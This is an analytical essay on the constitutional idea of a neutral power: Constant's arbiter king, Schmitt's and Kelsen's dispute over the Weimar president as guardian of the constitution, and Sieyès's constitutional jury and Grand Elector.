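# Neutral power: Benjamin Constant's constitutional king, Carl Schmitt's elected president, and whether a guardian with power can be impartial

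## Who settles a conflict between the powers of a state?

In constitutional theory, a neutral power is an authority outside the legislature, the ministry and the courts that ends conflicts between them without doing their work. The Swiss-French writer and politician Benjamin Constant made the term (*pouvoir neutre*) famous in 1814 and 1815 and assigned the role to a hereditary king. Brazil in 1824 and Portugal in 1826 adopted constitutions modelled on his ideas. A century later, the German jurist Carl Schmitt claimed the same role for the elected president of the Weimar Republic, the German state of 1919 to 1933. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen replied that an elected politician with emergency powers cannot be neutral.

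Constant and Schmitt had in mind the kind of conflict in which a parliament votes down the budget and the ministers who proposed it, thinking the vote irresponsible, refuse to resign. The ministers go on collecting taxes and paying soldiers, arguing that a state cannot simply stop, and parliament answers that nobody has authorised them to spend anything. Each side can cite the constitution, and no court has jurisdiction over the dispute. Prussia got into roughly this position in 1862, when the lower house refused money for an army reform and Otto von Bismarck then governed for four years without a lawful budget. The king had the authority to end the dispute, but the army reform was his own project, so he backed his minister and dissolved the house. The voters re-elected the opposition.

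### Ways into a deadlock and ways out

Deadlocks of this sort are a drawback of the separation of powers, in which different bodies make the laws, carry them out and judge cases under them. No single body can do everything, but each can obstruct the others. Constant called these powers "active" because they do the daily work of the state.

In a constitutional monarchy, the king or queen rules within limits set by a constitution. The power this leaves the monarch varies widely. The German emperor after 1871 chose his chancellor without a vote of parliament, while a British monarch today acts, with few exceptions, on the advice of ministers.

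Ministerial responsibility means that ministers answer to parliament for what the government does. In a fully parliamentary system, they must resign if parliament withdraws its confidence. That rule alone would let a willing majority end the budget quarrel, but Prussia did not have it. Ministerial responsibility is paired with countersignature, which makes an act of the head of state invalid until a minister also signs it. The minister who signs takes responsibility for the act, so the monarch can stay above criticism.

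Dissolution ends an elected chamber's term early so that voters can choose a new one. It passes the conflict to them, which helps only if they give a clear answer. In Prussia they did, but the king and Bismarck ignored it. A veto is the head of state's refusal to let a bill become law. It may be final, or it may only delay the bill or send it to another body. Queen Anne was the last British monarch to use one, in 1708. A pardon lifts a convicted person's punishment, giving relief from a judgment that neither parliament nor the ministers may overturn.

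The powers to dissolve a chamber, veto a law, pardon an offender and dismiss a minister all let their holder stop or undo somebody else's action without taking over the job. A king can dissolve a chamber without writing laws, or dismiss a minister without running a department. Because the powers share this feature, they can be thought of as a group that one separate office could hold.

### The regress

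Whoever holds these powers can misuse them. A king might dissolve every chamber that opposes him, or pardon every official who breaks the law on his behalf. If a constitution sets a council over the king to prevent this, the council has the last word and could misuse its power too. Adding another office above the council would only raise the same problem for that office.

The drafters of a constitution can avoid an endless series of arbiters, each supervising the one below, in two ways. They can place one office beyond anyone's control, but must then trust its holder or its traditions to keep it honest. Or they can have offices check each other, for instance by letting parliament start the removal of the same arbiter who can dissolve parliament. This leaves no office unrestrained, but two bodies that can each remove the other have a reason to strike first, and the arbiter then becomes a party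 to the kind of conflict the office exists to settle.

German lawyers of the 1920s discussed this question using the term "guardian of the constitution" (*Hüter der Verfassung*), the office or body that makes the final decision when someone claims that the constitution has been violated or is in danger.

### Constant, Schmitt and Kelsen

Constant (1767–1830) came to the question after twenty years of failed French regimes. He supported the republic from 1795 and backed the coups of 1797 and 1799, the second of which brought Napoleon Bonaparte to power. Napoleon gave him a seat in the Tribunat, a chamber that debated bills, but forced him out in 1802, largely because of his speeches. Constant published his constitutional scheme in 1814, after Napoleon had fallen and Louis XVIII had returned as king. When Napoleon regained power in March 1815, for the period known as the Hundred Days, Constant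 agreed to work for him. According to Liberty Fund's *Constant's Political Thought*, he became a councillor of state, drew up a new constitution nicknamed the "Benjamine", and published his *Principles of Politics*. He thus recommended much the same office first for a Bourbon king and then for Bonaparte. This may have been opportunism, but it is also consistent with his caring more about the design of the office than about who held it.

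Schmitt (1888–1985) wrote in a republic whose parliament, the Reichstag, was breaking down. Vinx, in *The Guardian of the Constitution*, an English edition of the texts by Schmitt and Kelsen, describes how from 1930 the parties could no longer form a majority behind any government, so chancellors governed through the president's emergency decrees. The first of these chancellors, Heinrich Brüning, had no majority to pass his laws, but he stayed in office because the democratic parties tolerated him. Schmitt set out his case for the president in articles and then, in 1931, in the book *Der Hüter der Verfassung*. In 1932 he acted as counsel for the federal government when the state of Prussia challenged one of these decrees in court.

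Kelsen (1881–1973) argued that the guardian should be a constitutional court, not the president. He helped to draft the Austrian constitution of 1920, which allowed such a court to strike down federal and provincial laws, and he was a judge on that court until 1929. In 1928 he told the association of German public law teachers that a constitution without a constitutional court remains second-rate law, since nothing compels the legislature to respect it. He published the argument in 1929, Schmitt attacked it, and Kelsen answered in 1931 with *Who Ought to Be the Guardian of the Constitution?*, a long review of Schmitt's book. Vinx notes that Kelsen had by then lost his seat on the Austrian court after a constitutional reform, so the regress applies to courts too.

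### The president in the Weimar constitution

The dispute between Schmitt and Kelsen depends on what powers the German constitution of 1919 gave the president. The assembly that wrote it first had to settle whether Germany should have a president at all. Hugo Haase, who spoke for the left-wing Independent Social Democrats, argued that it should not. He said that a president who kept within the limits of a parliamentary system would leave his powers to his ministers and be an ornament the republic could not afford, while one who overstepped those limits would push the country towards personal rule. Hugo Preuss, the constitution's principal draftsman, replied that replacing the president with a directorate would produce a cabinet incapable of making decisions, and then calls for a Bonaparte. He thought a constitution with so many elections and committees needed one fixed point.

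Preuss's side, which wanted a strong president, won. The majority rejected the French model, in which parliament elected the president and he took care never to offend it. It also rejected the American model, because an American president picks a cabinet that doesn't need the legislature's confidence. The majority hoped to give a republic a head of state strong enough to balance the parliament, which until then only parliamentary monarchies had possessed. This head of state would act in the name of the people.

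These are the main provisions in the official text, *Die Verfassung des Deutschen Reichs* (1919):

| Article | Rule or power | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | The whole German people elects the president. | Candidates must be Germans aged 35 or over. |
| 43 | The term is seven years, and a president may stand again. | The Reichstag can, by a two-thirds majority, call a popular vote on his removal. |
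| 25 | The president may dissolve the Reichstag. | He may do so only once for the same cause, and an election must follow within sixty days. |
| 53 | The president appoints and dismisses the chancellor and, on the chancellor's proposal, the ministers. | Under article 54 they need the confidence of the Reichstag, and must resign if it expressly withdraws it. |
| 73 | The president may send a law that the Reichstag has passed to a referendum. | He must decide within a month. |
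| 48 | The president may take the measures needed to restore public security and order, if necessary with armed force. | He must inform the Reichstag at once, and must revoke the measures if it demands this. |
| 50 | The president issues orders, including military ones. | Each needs the countersignature of the chancellor or the competent minister, who thereby takes responsibility. |

On paper nearly every power has its check. How well the checks hold depends on how the articles work in combination.

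Direct election gave the president the same claim as the Reichstag to have been chosen by the people. His claim was simpler in one respect, because he was one man, while the Reichstag had several hundred members from quarrelling parties. The electoral law of 1920 required a candidate to win more than half the votes on the first ballot. If nobody did, the candidate with the most votes on a second ballot won, and parties could agree on someone who had not stood in the first. The Social Democrats had misgivings about this system and had argued for a five-year term. In 1920, when Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg was rumoured to be running, they warned that a popularly elected president might claim powers that would burden the whole system of government.

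Article 43 of the Weimar Constitution is the clearest example of the circle. Once two-thirds of the Reichstag had voted to remove the president, he was suspended from office and the people decided whether he should go. If they voted to keep him, the vote counted as a new election, which gave him seven more years, and the Reichstag was dissolved, so members had to be very sure of public opinion before they voted for removal.

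The president appoints the chancellor who countersigns his orders and can dismiss him. This weakens countersignature, which looks like the strongest check in the table because it covers every order the president gives. The check works well when the chancellor also depends on a parliamentary majority, because the president must then find someone the majority will accept too. Without a majority, the chancellor only has to satisfy the president. Vinx observes that this happened after 1930, when chancellors came to depend more on the president's trust than on parliament.

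The first paragraph of article 48 let the president use the army to compel a *Land*, one of the German states, to fulfil its duties under federal law. The second let him use the army against threats to public order and temporarily suspend seven basic rights: personal liberty, the privacy of the home and of the post, free expression, assembly, association and property. The article left the details to a later statute, which the Reichstag never passed. The main safeguard was the Reichstag's right to demand that the president revoke his measures, but he could remove that safeguard for a time by dissolving the Reichstag under article 25. The country then had up to sixty days to vote and the new chamber up to thirty more to meet, so there could be no Reichstag to make the demand for as long as ninety days. Article 25 forbade a second dissolution for the same cause but named nobody to judge whether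 two causes were the same.

The president's referendum powers come closest to plain arbitration. Under article 74, the Reichsrat, which represented the state governments, could object to a law passed by the Reichstag. If the two chambers failed to agree, the president could call a referendum within three months; if he did not, the law failed. If the Reichstag overrode the objection by a two-thirds majority, he had to either publish the law or call a referendum. He did not write any part of the law, but his choice of procedure could decide whether it took effect.

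No ordinary court could hear a dispute between the Reichstag and the president, or between the Reichstag and the cabinet. The *Staatsgerichtshof*, a special tribunal for constitutional cases, could hear disputes between the states, between a state and the federation, and in some cases within a state. The Reichstag's only recourse against the president was to impeach him under article 59 for a culpable breach of the constitution or a federal law, and impeachment required the same two-thirds majority as a constitutional amendment. The president was also responsible for enforcing the judgments the tribunal gave under its ordinary jurisdiction. The Reichsgericht, the country's highest ordinary court, had claimed in 1925 that judges could refuse to apply an unconstitutional statute in the case before them, but this power did not provide a way to settle an open conflict between two organs of the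 state.

In this system, the budget quarrel from the beginning is easy to settle if a majority of the Reichstag wants the ministers gone, because it can vote them out under article 54. It is harder to settle if a majority opposes the budget but there is no majority for another government, or even for a vote of no confidence. The president can dismiss the chancellor, which gives the opposition a victory. He can dissolve the Reichstag and leave the chancellor in office during the campaign. Or he can put the budget into force by decree, if he is willing to treat the lack of one as a danger to public order. Each of these would break the deadlock, but each favours one side. Doing nothing favours the ministers, who can refuse to resign and stay in office until someone removes them.

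A guardian must be strong enough to end a conflict that the other powers cannot end themselves, and must be impartial in it. Constant believed that a king could be both, and Schmitt claimed the same of the president. Kelsen accepted that the president was strong but denied that he could be impartial.

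## Constant's argument for a neutral power

Constant published the argument twice within a year, under two different rulers. Vincent (2015), in *Benjamin Constant and Constitutionalism*, dates the first version, *Réflexions sur les constitutions*, to 24 May 1814. Louis XVIII issued his constitution, the Charter, eleven days later, so the book probably came too late to influence it. The second version is chapter 2 of the *Principles of Politics*, which Constant published in May 1815 in support of Napoleon's new constitution. He copied whole pages from the first text into the second, so the passages he reworded deserve attention.

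In the *Cours de politique constitutionnelle*, the collection of his constitutional writings, Constant calls royal power neutral and ministerial power active. When the active powers collide, he argues, the neutral power should preserve and repair "without being hostile" to any of them.

In 1814 Constant placed the neutral power in a king already surrounded by traditions and memories. In 1815 he added that by royal power he meant the power of the head of state, "whatever title he bears". The most likely reason for the change is that Napoleon had few such traditions behind him.

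### The jammed springs

The argument compares the state to a machine. It has five steps:

1. The executive, legislative and judicial powers are three springs, and each must do its part in the general movement.
2. The springs sometimes slip out of place, and then they cross, collide and block one another.
3. When this happens, some force has to put them back.
4. That force cannot lie in one of the springs, which would use it to destroy the others.
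5. It must therefore lie outside them and be neutral "in some sort", so that it acts wherever it is needed.

In his discussion of dissolution, Constant argues that such a force is needed even if politicians often find a compromise in the end. If an assembly refuses to pass any law or provide for any need, and the government has no right to dissolve it, no lawful way of governing is left. He says that if the constitution offers no remedy, the deadlock will be settled by force. He had seen this happen in the coup of 1797, which he backed. Three of the five directors who governed the French republic used troops to purge a legislature they had no right to dissolve.

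Constant uses history to support his claim that no active power can safely hold the restoring force. When the legislature held it, he argues, law spread to everything and tyranny had no limits. His examples are the Long Parliament in England, the popular assemblies of the Italian republics and, at some periods, the French revolutionary Convention. When the executive held it, despotism followed, as with the dictatorship at Rome.

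Constant's main example is Rome, which he uses to argue that a safeguard controlled by one side becomes a weapon against the other. The people and the senate each wanted guarantees against the other, and each kept control of its own. When popular risings threatened the state, the Romans created dictators, whom Constant describes as devoted to the patrician class. Patrician oppression then drove the plebeians to despair, and they added the tribunes, a purely popular authority, while leaving the dictatorship in place. The two sides were still enemies, and each was now stronger. Plebeian decrees bound patricians who had no part in making them, and senate decrees bound plebeians in the same way. Constant simplifies the history, since the Romans appointed most of their early dictators to fight wars, but his point about the rival decrees doesn't depend on why dictators were appointed.

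Constant uses Carthage to argue that adding more bodies of the same kind cannot solve the problem of an endless series of arbiters. The Carthaginians created the suffetes, their chief magistrates, to limit the senate, then a tribunal of a hundred to restrain the suffetes, then a tribunal of five to contain the hundred. Following the philosopher Condillac, Constant observes that each new authority needed a limit as much as the one it was supposed to limit. He concludes that the arbiter has to differ in kind from the powers it restrains.

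One gap in Constant's argument is that the power to restore order among the branches of government could be divided among the branches themselves, so that each holds some of it and none holds enough to destroy the others. The United States constitution works roughly like this, since the president can veto bills and Congress can override the veto or remove him. Constant's closest reply is the example of Rome, which shows only that one way of dividing this power failed.

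The other gap is more serious. Constant argues that if one of the active powers held the restoring force, that power would use it to destroy the others, but being outside the active powers doesn't stop someone from doing the same. Constant needs to add that the outsider would gain nothing by destroying them and could not take over their work if he did. In the rest of his theory, he tries to secure both conditions.

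### Taking the executive power away from the king

A king who runs the government cannot be a neutral arbiter between the powers of the state, because he holds one of them. Constant can make him neutral only by separating royal power from executive power, which he gives to the ministers. In 1814 he calls this distinction "perhaps" the key to all political organisation, and in 1815 he repeats the claim without the "perhaps".

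Constant did not claim to have invented the idea of a neutral power, at least at first. In 1814 he wrote that he had found the germ of it in the writings of "a very enlightened man" who had died in the Revolution. Várela Suanzes (1991), in *La monarquía en el pensamiento de Benjamín Constant*, identifies this man as the Count of Clermont-Tonnerre, one of the leading admirers of the English constitution in the French assembly of 1789. Clermont-Tonnerre had distinguished two powers within monarchy: an executive power with definite prerogatives, and a royal power that rests on memories and religious traditions. In the passage Constant quotes, Clermont-Tonnerre uses this distinction to explain where royal power gets its support. Constant added the idea that royal power should settle conflicts between the other powers.

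Constant omitted the credit from the 1815 chapter, where he presented the distinction in a footnote as a truth that nobody had ever stated. In 1830 he acknowledged another debt, to Emmanuel Sieyès, the constitutional theorist of the Revolution, who had taught that the head of state should choose but not govern.

The chapter of 1815 opens with a legal argument for separating royal from ministerial power. Under the constitution, the monarch is inviolable and the ministers are responsible. If ministers were the king's blind instruments, it would be absurd and unjust to hold them responsible to anyone but him. Yet they answer to the nation, and in some cases the king's orders do not excuse them, so they must have some power of their own. Constant had already answered the objection that this power comes from the king. In 1814 he agreed that it does, but wrote that this no more makes the ministers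 the king than being elected by the people makes an assembly the people.

In practice, the king proposes and orders things only through ministers, who countersign his acts and introduce bills in their own names. He decides alone only on appointments, including those of the ministers.

The two texts divide the powers differently. In the Didier edition of the *Cours de politique constitutionnelle*, the work of 1814 opens with a list of five: royal, executive, representative, judicial and municipal. (A later editor, Édouard Laboulaye, complained of occasional tampering with the text in that edition, so municipal power may not be original to the list.) The 1815 text also lists five but omits municipal power and splits representative power between a hereditary chamber, which represents "duration", and an elected chamber, which represents "opinion". Because the hereditary chamber is now a separate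 power, the king needs a way of dealing with it too.

Constant also changes the king's own position, from the middle of the other powers in 1814 to the middle "but above" them in 1815, when he calls the king's authority both superior and intermediate. He does not explain how one person can be both. An intermediary can help two parties agree, while a superior can overrule them, and the powers Constant gives the king are mostly powers to overrule.

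### Removing without punishing

Constant regards the dismissal of ministers as the hardest problem in constitutional design, and he lists past solutions that failed. The Cretans had a sort of lawful insurrection that deposed every magistrate at once. A law of Athens allowed any citizen to kill an official who attacked the liberty of the republic, and a Roman law had the same purpose. In a crisis, Florence set up the *ballia* on the spot, an extraordinary council with full powers and the right to dismiss anybody.

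In each case the right of dismissal belonged to whoever could seize it, and those who seized it used it to rule. The ballia executed officials, imprisoned them and took their property because it had no other way to remove them from office. After throwing Florence into disorder, it became the chief instrument of the Medici. Constant uses the ballia to argue that the authority to remove rulers must exist before a crisis, because otherwise the winning party will create and control it. He also argues that this authority must have no power to punish, so that removal does not turn into revenge.

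The English king meets both requirements. He can dismiss ministers without convicting them of a fault, a crime or a guilty plan, and they go home as ordinary citizens. Constant thinks this matters because people fight less hard to keep an office they can lose safely. He writes that a constitution has a great vice if it leaves powerful men no alternative "between their power and the scaffold". A minister who expects a trial when he falls will defend his power to protect himself, and an assembly whose members face prosecution will become furious with fear.

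This is the best argument in the chapter, but it depends little on having a monarch, since a parliament that votes ministers out of office also removes them without punishing them. Constant would answer that somebody still has to be able to dissolve the parliament.

### Dissolution, new peers, veto and pardon

Constant defends at length the king's power to dissolve the assembly as a check on it. He says assemblies pass too many laws because legislating satisfies their members' need to act and lets them enjoy feeling necessary. They also fall under the control of determined minorities. He estimates that three-quarters of the Convention abhorred the crimes of the early republic, yet a small group subdued them, and that two-thirds of the Long Parliament wanted the peace they kept voting down. An assembly's own rules cannot protect against this, since the majority that made them can lift them,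 so the check must come from outside. Constant argues that dissolution is an appeal to the people rather than an insult to them, provided that elections are free.

Charles Comte reviewed Constant's book in *Le Censeur* in 1815 (*Compte-rendu des Principes de politique applicables à tous les gouvernements représentatifs*). He accepted that a parliamentary government needs the power to dissolve the assembly, but warned that this power could destroy liberty unless the constitution forced the prince to summon a new assembly at once. Under French law at the time, a ruler who had dissolved the assembly could raise taxes and conscripts by decree. His officials would enforce the decrees, and his agents would hear the complaints. Comte therefore wanted independent courts to judge every dispute over taxation, conscription and resistance to arbitrary power. Bismarck's four years without a lawful budget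 partly support him. The Prussian king did call new elections, but his government still collected the taxes.

The king cannot dissolve the hereditary chamber, so in 1815 Constant lets him change its majority by creating as many new peers as he likes. His example is from 1783, when George III of Britain dismissed the coalition ministry of Lord North and Charles James Fox. Nearly all of parliament backed the coalition, but when the king dissolved the House of Commons, the voters sided with his new ministers. Constant says that if the coalition had also held the House of Lords, it could have defied both king and nation unless the king was free to add peers.

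Constant leaves out that George III was a party to the conflict before he settled it. The king had let the Lords know that he would regard anyone who voted for the coalition's India bill as his enemy, and they rejected it. The voters' approval of the result doesn't show that he was neutral.

Comte had a sharper objection to the unlimited creation of peers. He asked, jokingly, whether there should also be a right to create unlimited kings to overcome their resistance to the assemblies, if a chamber's possible obstinacy justifies creating unlimited peers. There is a real weakness here, because Constant has a remedy for the obstinacy of every power except the royal one. He admits that a king might lower the peerage's standing by creating too many peers, and the only safeguard he offers is the king's interest in not degrading the body that supports him.

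Constant argues that the king's veto must be absolute, because a suspensive veto, which only delays a law, makes people argue about the delay instead of the law itself. His example is the decree of 1792 against priests, when Louis XVI had only a suspensive veto. If the veto had been absolute, Constant says, the debate would have been about whether the decree was just, and it would have been easy to prove that it wasn't. Instead, people said that the priests were stirring up France today and the king refused to restrain them for two years.

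His other reasons for the veto fit the theory badly. He argues that those who carry out laws learn from experience what is possible, while an assembly only has to decide what it wants and leave the rest to others. He adds that an authority that must enforce a law it disapproves of loses the obedience of its agents and the respect of the public. These are good reasons for giving a veto to those who execute the laws, but on Constant's own account the ministers do that, rather than the king.

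Critics of the distinction between king and ministers pointed to George III, whose personal will had prevailed over that of his ministers when he refused to extend civil rights to Catholics. Constant replied that a king has the right to maintain what exists, and that this right makes royal power neutral and preserving. Only ministers, he argued, can propose what does not yet exist. If the laws against Catholics had not been in force, the king could not have made any minister propose them. Constant thought the refusal wrong in principle and harmful in its effects, but he insisted that the king had stayed within his limits.

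The reply preserves the distinction, but a king who may block any change and may not start one is not neutral between those who want the change and those who don't. In 1801, for example, George III's religious scruple decided the question of Catholic emancipation against Catholics.

The pardon is the least contested of the tools. Constant considers the objection that if a law is just, nobody should be able to stop its execution, and if it is unjust, the legislature should change it. He replies that this would work if every act had its own law. But a general law can be perfectly just for only one set of circumstances, so someone has to reconcile it with fairness in the individual case. Where no one may pardon, courts misuse other rules to avoid harsh sentences. The French court of cassation, which could annul judgments for errors of law, had sometimes looked for trivial defects of form as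 grounds for quashing them.

Constant sums up these tools in 1814 by calling royal power "the judicial power of the other powers". A court is a neutral authority that separates citizens who injure one another and rules on their claims. Constant argues that the king should do the same for public powers when they are about to injure one another.

The comparison with a judge fits the king's position, since he is a third party who does not do the work of either side, but it does not fit his procedure. A judge waits for a complaint, applies an existing rule and must find a fault before ordering a remedy. Constant's king acts when he thinks fit, with no rule to apply, and the great merit of dismissal is supposed to be that he can use it without finding any fault.

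### Six conditions for neutrality

Constant never lists what makes a power neutral, but the two texts together yield six conditions:

1. **It stands outside the active powers.** It is not one of the springs and does not belong to any of them.
2. **It has no interest in one side's victory.** Its holder does better when the powers work together than when one overthrows another.
3. **It cannot act in the others' place.** Laws still need both chambers, executive acts need a minister's signature, and only independent courts give judgments.
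4. **It is permanent.** An authority that a crisis creates cannot be calm, and the party that gets hold of it will not stop at what is just.
5. **It can remove but not punish.** It may take power away from people or assemblies that have become dangerous, but it may not condemn, imprison, dispossess or banish anyone.
6. **It has public respect behind it.** In 1814 Constant says that the king's standing in public opinion is the basis of his political power.

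A drafter can write most of these into a constitution, but not the holder's lack of a personal stake or the public's respect. An arbiter can also lose that respect over time, because every dismissal or dissolution disappoints somebody. Constant answers that people do not compare a hereditary monarch with his ministers, so the friends of a fallen minister attack the new ministry and leave the king alone.

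The list also puts some of the king's powers in doubt. If he creates enough peers to change a chamber's majority, he chooses the people who will pass a law, even though he does not pass it in the chamber's place. That is at least close to what the third condition forbids.

### Does the king gain from balance?

Constant's argument depends mostly on the claim that the king has every interest in keeping the balance and none in upsetting it. To support this, Constant describes the king of a free country as "a being apart". Because the king can never return to ordinary life, he is free of its passions and of the ambitions that temporary officials develop because they may return to it. He inherits his dignity from his family and protects it by leaving political struggles to his ministers. His position should therefore give him a calm that nobody in a lower one can have.

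This is partly right, since a minister who loses office may lose everything he has worked for, while a king who loses a ministry appoints another. But a king can have a stake in a conflict without wanting office. The Prussian king of 1862 had no wish to sit in the lower house or do its work, but he wanted his army reform. George III had nothing to gain in rank from keeping Catholics out of public life, yet his conscience gave him a stake in the matter. Conflicts between the powers of a state are nearly always about some policy, and a king can care a great deal about the policy even if he is indifferent to which body wins.

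In 1814 Constant says that a king has no "well-understood" interest in disturbing the balance, but in both texts he concedes that people do not always follow their well-understood interest. With that qualifier, no counterexample can refute the claim, because a king who upsets the balance has misunderstood his interest. But a king acts on his interest as he understands it, so the qualified claim gives the public no protection.

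Constant therefore adds the precaution that the king must be unable to act in place of the other powers. This relies on the limits of the king's office rather than on his motives. Each of his tools stays within those limits when he uses it alone, but he can do much more by using them in sequence. A king can dismiss ministers until he finds some who share his aims, dissolve the elected chamber in the hope of a friendlier one, fill the upper house with new peers and veto whatever still displeases him. Várela Suanzes remarks that these powers gave the monarch a share, sometimes a large one, in the political direction of the state.

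Constant writes that an English king who wanted liberal laws would only have to change his ministers. This doesn't alarm him, because he thinks a king who defied public opinion would find no minister to serve him, while a thousand would offer themselves for popular measures. So the real check on the neutral power is public opinion and politicians' reluctance to oppose it. But in 1829, while Constant was still alive, Charles X of France found ministers willing to pursue an unpopular course.

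Constant sees a neutral power at work only in England, and a footnote to his 1814 text weakens that evidence. He admits that the English constitution establishes the king's neutrality "more in fact than in law". It also contains royal prerogatives that he considers incompatible with neutrality and thinks other nations should not copy. He says that the force of circumstances introduced neutrality, and that every constitutional monarchy must produce it.

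Várela Suanzes describes how, after the revolution of 1688, English kings had to give up more and more power to a cabinet that answered to parliament, through unwritten conventions rather than statutes or judgments. If the king's neutrality came from this loss of power, the English case shows that a monarch who has lost most of his power tends to stay out of conflicts. It gives much less reason to expect the same of a monarch who can still use an absolute veto and has full discretion over ministers, chambers and peers.

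Constant saw part of this danger. In the footnote that ends the 1815 chapter, he says that nations, believing kings to be disinterested and impartial, have often given them arbitrary power over individual liberty that they would never have given to ministers. Granting this power destroyed the impartiality that had been the excuse for granting it. Either the new power passes to the ministers, or the king stops being neutral and becomes "a kind of minister", more dangerous than the others because nobody can hold him responsible.

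## Whether the neutral power must be a king

Constant first gave the neutral power to a collective body. He did so in a manuscript he was working on around 1802, and never published, about whether a large country could have a republican constitution. There he called it the preserving power (*pouvoir préservateur*). Jaume's *Sieyes et le sens du jury constitutionnaire* (2002) quotes a passage in which Constant calls this body "the judicial power of the other powers", a phrase he later used for royal power.

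Constant had republican models for a neutral power. Emmanuel Sieyès, whose influence he acknowledged in 1830, had tried to design a guardian for the French republic in 1795 and again in 1799.

### Sieyès's constitutional jury

In the summer of 1795 the Convention, which had abolished the monarchy and governed through the Terror, was drafting a new constitution. Sieyès asked the deputies who would hear complaints when somebody violated it. He gave his answer in a speech of 5 August, which appears in English in Sieyès's *The Essential Political Writings* (2014).

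He proposed a constitutional jury of 108 members. The Convention would elect the first jury by secret ballot, drawing a third from each of the three assemblies that had sat since 1789. After that, 36 members would leave every year, and the jury would choose their successors from the 250 legislators whose terms in the two chambers had just ended.

Either chamber could bring a complaint to the jury, and so could a minority that accused its own majority. Any citizen could complain, but he paid a fine if the jury found his case baseless. The jury could annul acts of the two chambers, of the voters' assemblies and of the highest court of appeal. It had no authority over ministers and officials, because ordinary courts could try them. It could not open a case itself, because Sieyès thought this power would give it too much influence over the other institutions.

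It is less clear whether the jury could have struck down a law for its content. In a speech on 20 July, Sieyès had wanted the jury to hear complaints against the legislature's decrees, but in August he wrote of "acts". Jaume, following the jurist Michel Troper, takes this to mean that the jury would check only whether the chambers had followed the rules when they passed a law.

Every ten years, Sieyès's jury would also publish proposals for amending the constitution. At least a tenth of its members, drawn by lot each year, would decide cases in which the law would force a judge to act against his conscience. Sieyès meant this to partly replace the royal pardon, which he thought the Revolution had been wrong to abolish.

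He expected legislators to respect the jury because they would hope to join it. A seat was to be an honour at the end of a career, and a deputy who had treated the constitution carelessly would not get one. But this incentive would end once a deputy joined the jury. A third of the jury was to leave each year, so he would serve for about three years. If he wanted another post afterwards, he would have reason to please the people who could give him one.

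Brown (2024) argues in *Sieyès's Constitutional Jury, the Pennsylvania Council of Censors, and the Debate* that the Council of Censors in Pennsylvania's constitution of 1776 influenced Sieyès's plan for a constitutional jury. Brown sees the jury as an openly political guardian and argues that historians are wrong to treat it as the ancestor of the modern constitutional court. Every seven years the voters of each city and county in Pennsylvania were to elect two censors, who had a year to investigate whether the legislature and the executive had kept to the constitution. The censors could publish censures, order impeachments and recommend the repeal of laws. Two-thirds of them could call a convention to amend the constitution.

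Pennsylvania's council met only once, in 1783 and 1784. It split along the state's existing party lines, and James Madison observed that the same members opposed each other on every question, however minor. The state abolished it in 1790. Sieyès's jury would have avoided popular elections by choosing its own members, but the retired legislators on it would have brought their party loyalties with them.

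There was also a French precedent. Jaume recalls that in 1793 a deputy named Kersaint proposed a tribunal of censors to check the form of laws. In 1795 Sieyès was rumoured to have borrowed from him.

The Convention rejected the jury. One deputy, Louvet, argued that the jury would have nothing to do, because the new constitution already divided the legislature into two chambers that would check each other. He also asked who would supervise the jury and hear complaints about it. Another, Thibaudeau, predicted that this guardian would become a master who chained the other powers to guard them more easily. According to Jaume, the deeper objection behind the speeches was that the people had entrusted their sovereignty to the two chambers, so no outside body had the standing to stop a law.

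Thibaudeau's warning doesn't fit this jury very well, since the jury could not start a case, dismiss anybody or command troops. Louvet's confidence in the two chambers lasted two years, until the coup of 1797. But the jury would not have prevented that coup either, because it could only annul acts that broke a rule, and a legislature can obstruct a government or refuse it money without breaking one.

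Fioravanti (2007), in *Sieyès et le jury constitutionnaire*, reads Sieyès's plan for a constitutional jury as an attempt to create a neutral power. That fairly describes the jury's position outside the legislature, the government and the ordinary courts. But the jury could do nothing about a conflict in which both sides were within their rights, which was the kind of conflict Constant mainly wanted a neutral power to resolve.

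### The Grand Elector and the fattened pig

Sieyès tried again in November 1799, after he and Napoleon Bonaparte overthrew the government. He dictated his ideas to a legislator, Antoine Boulay de la Meurthe. Others who heard them left accounts that differ on some points, including how many officials the new head of state would appoint.

This time Sieyès divided the guardian's work between two institutions. The Conservatory College would have at least a hundred members, who would serve for life, each with an income of 90,000 livres, and hold no other public office. The College would fill its own vacancies. The Grand Elector would head the executive without governing. He would appoint two consuls, one for domestic and one for foreign affairs, settle conflicts between them and dismiss them when he thought it necessary. Carius (2005), in *Le « cochon à l'engrais »*, adds that the College would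 choose him for life, that he would receive five million a year, and that he would not sign the government's acts, since a signature would make him responsible for them.

The College could remove the Grand Elector by "absorbing" him. It would elect him to one of its own seats, which were lucrative and held for life, and he would then have to resign his office or be guilty of treason. It could do the same to anyone whose popularity or ambition seemed to threaten public order. Constant later praised the English king's power to dismiss ministers without punishing them, and absorption applies the same principle to the head of state.

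Sieyès offered the post of Grand Elector to Bonaparte, who is supposed to have asked how a man of some talent and honour could accept the role of a pig fattened on a few millions. The remark comes from a memoir of Bonaparte's conversations in exile, published in 1823, and Carius questions whether he ever made it. The argument behind it is still a serious one, that if an office has no real power, able people will not want it and it will go to someone idle or vain.

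Sieyès could reply that he wanted the office to deter ambitious men, and that the right to dismiss the government is a real power. Bonaparte recognised that power and feared that a Grand Elector could dismiss him if he became consul for foreign affairs, with control of the army. He therefore objected to holding the office because it was too weak, and to serving under it because it was too strong. Sieyès asked him, "So you want to be king?"

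The mockery does point to a recruitment problem. An arbiter sometimes has to dismiss a popular general, and a person who took the job for the income and ceremonies may not dare to. Hereditary monarchy avoids attracting such people, since nobody applies to be king, but it can't ensure that the heir will have the courage either.

Boulay, who otherwise admired the plan, found a worse flaw in absorption, the College's power to remove the Grand Elector. It contradicted the claim that the Grand Elector answered to no one. In a crisis, the threat of removal would also encourage the holder of executive power to use force before the College could act, which is the usual difficulty with making two offices check each other.

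The Grand Elector could replace the government when it quarrelled with the chambers, but he could not dissolve the chambers and call new elections.

### The preserving power in Constant's manuscript

Constant's manuscript describes a republic with a legislature of two elected chambers, judges elected for life, and an executive of several people. The legislature appoints the executive but cannot act against it afterwards. Constant therefore gives a separate body, the preserving power, the authority to remove a dangerous executive or dissolve a dangerous legislature.

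Carius describes this power as a college whose members are appointed for life. According to Jaume, it could dissolve the chambers and dismiss the executive, and Constant called its authority "discretionary" but not "unlimited". It was discretionary because the college, unlike a court, did not have to follow fixed forms. But the college could only withdraw or suspend the powers of an office, and had no authority to take even slight action against an individual.

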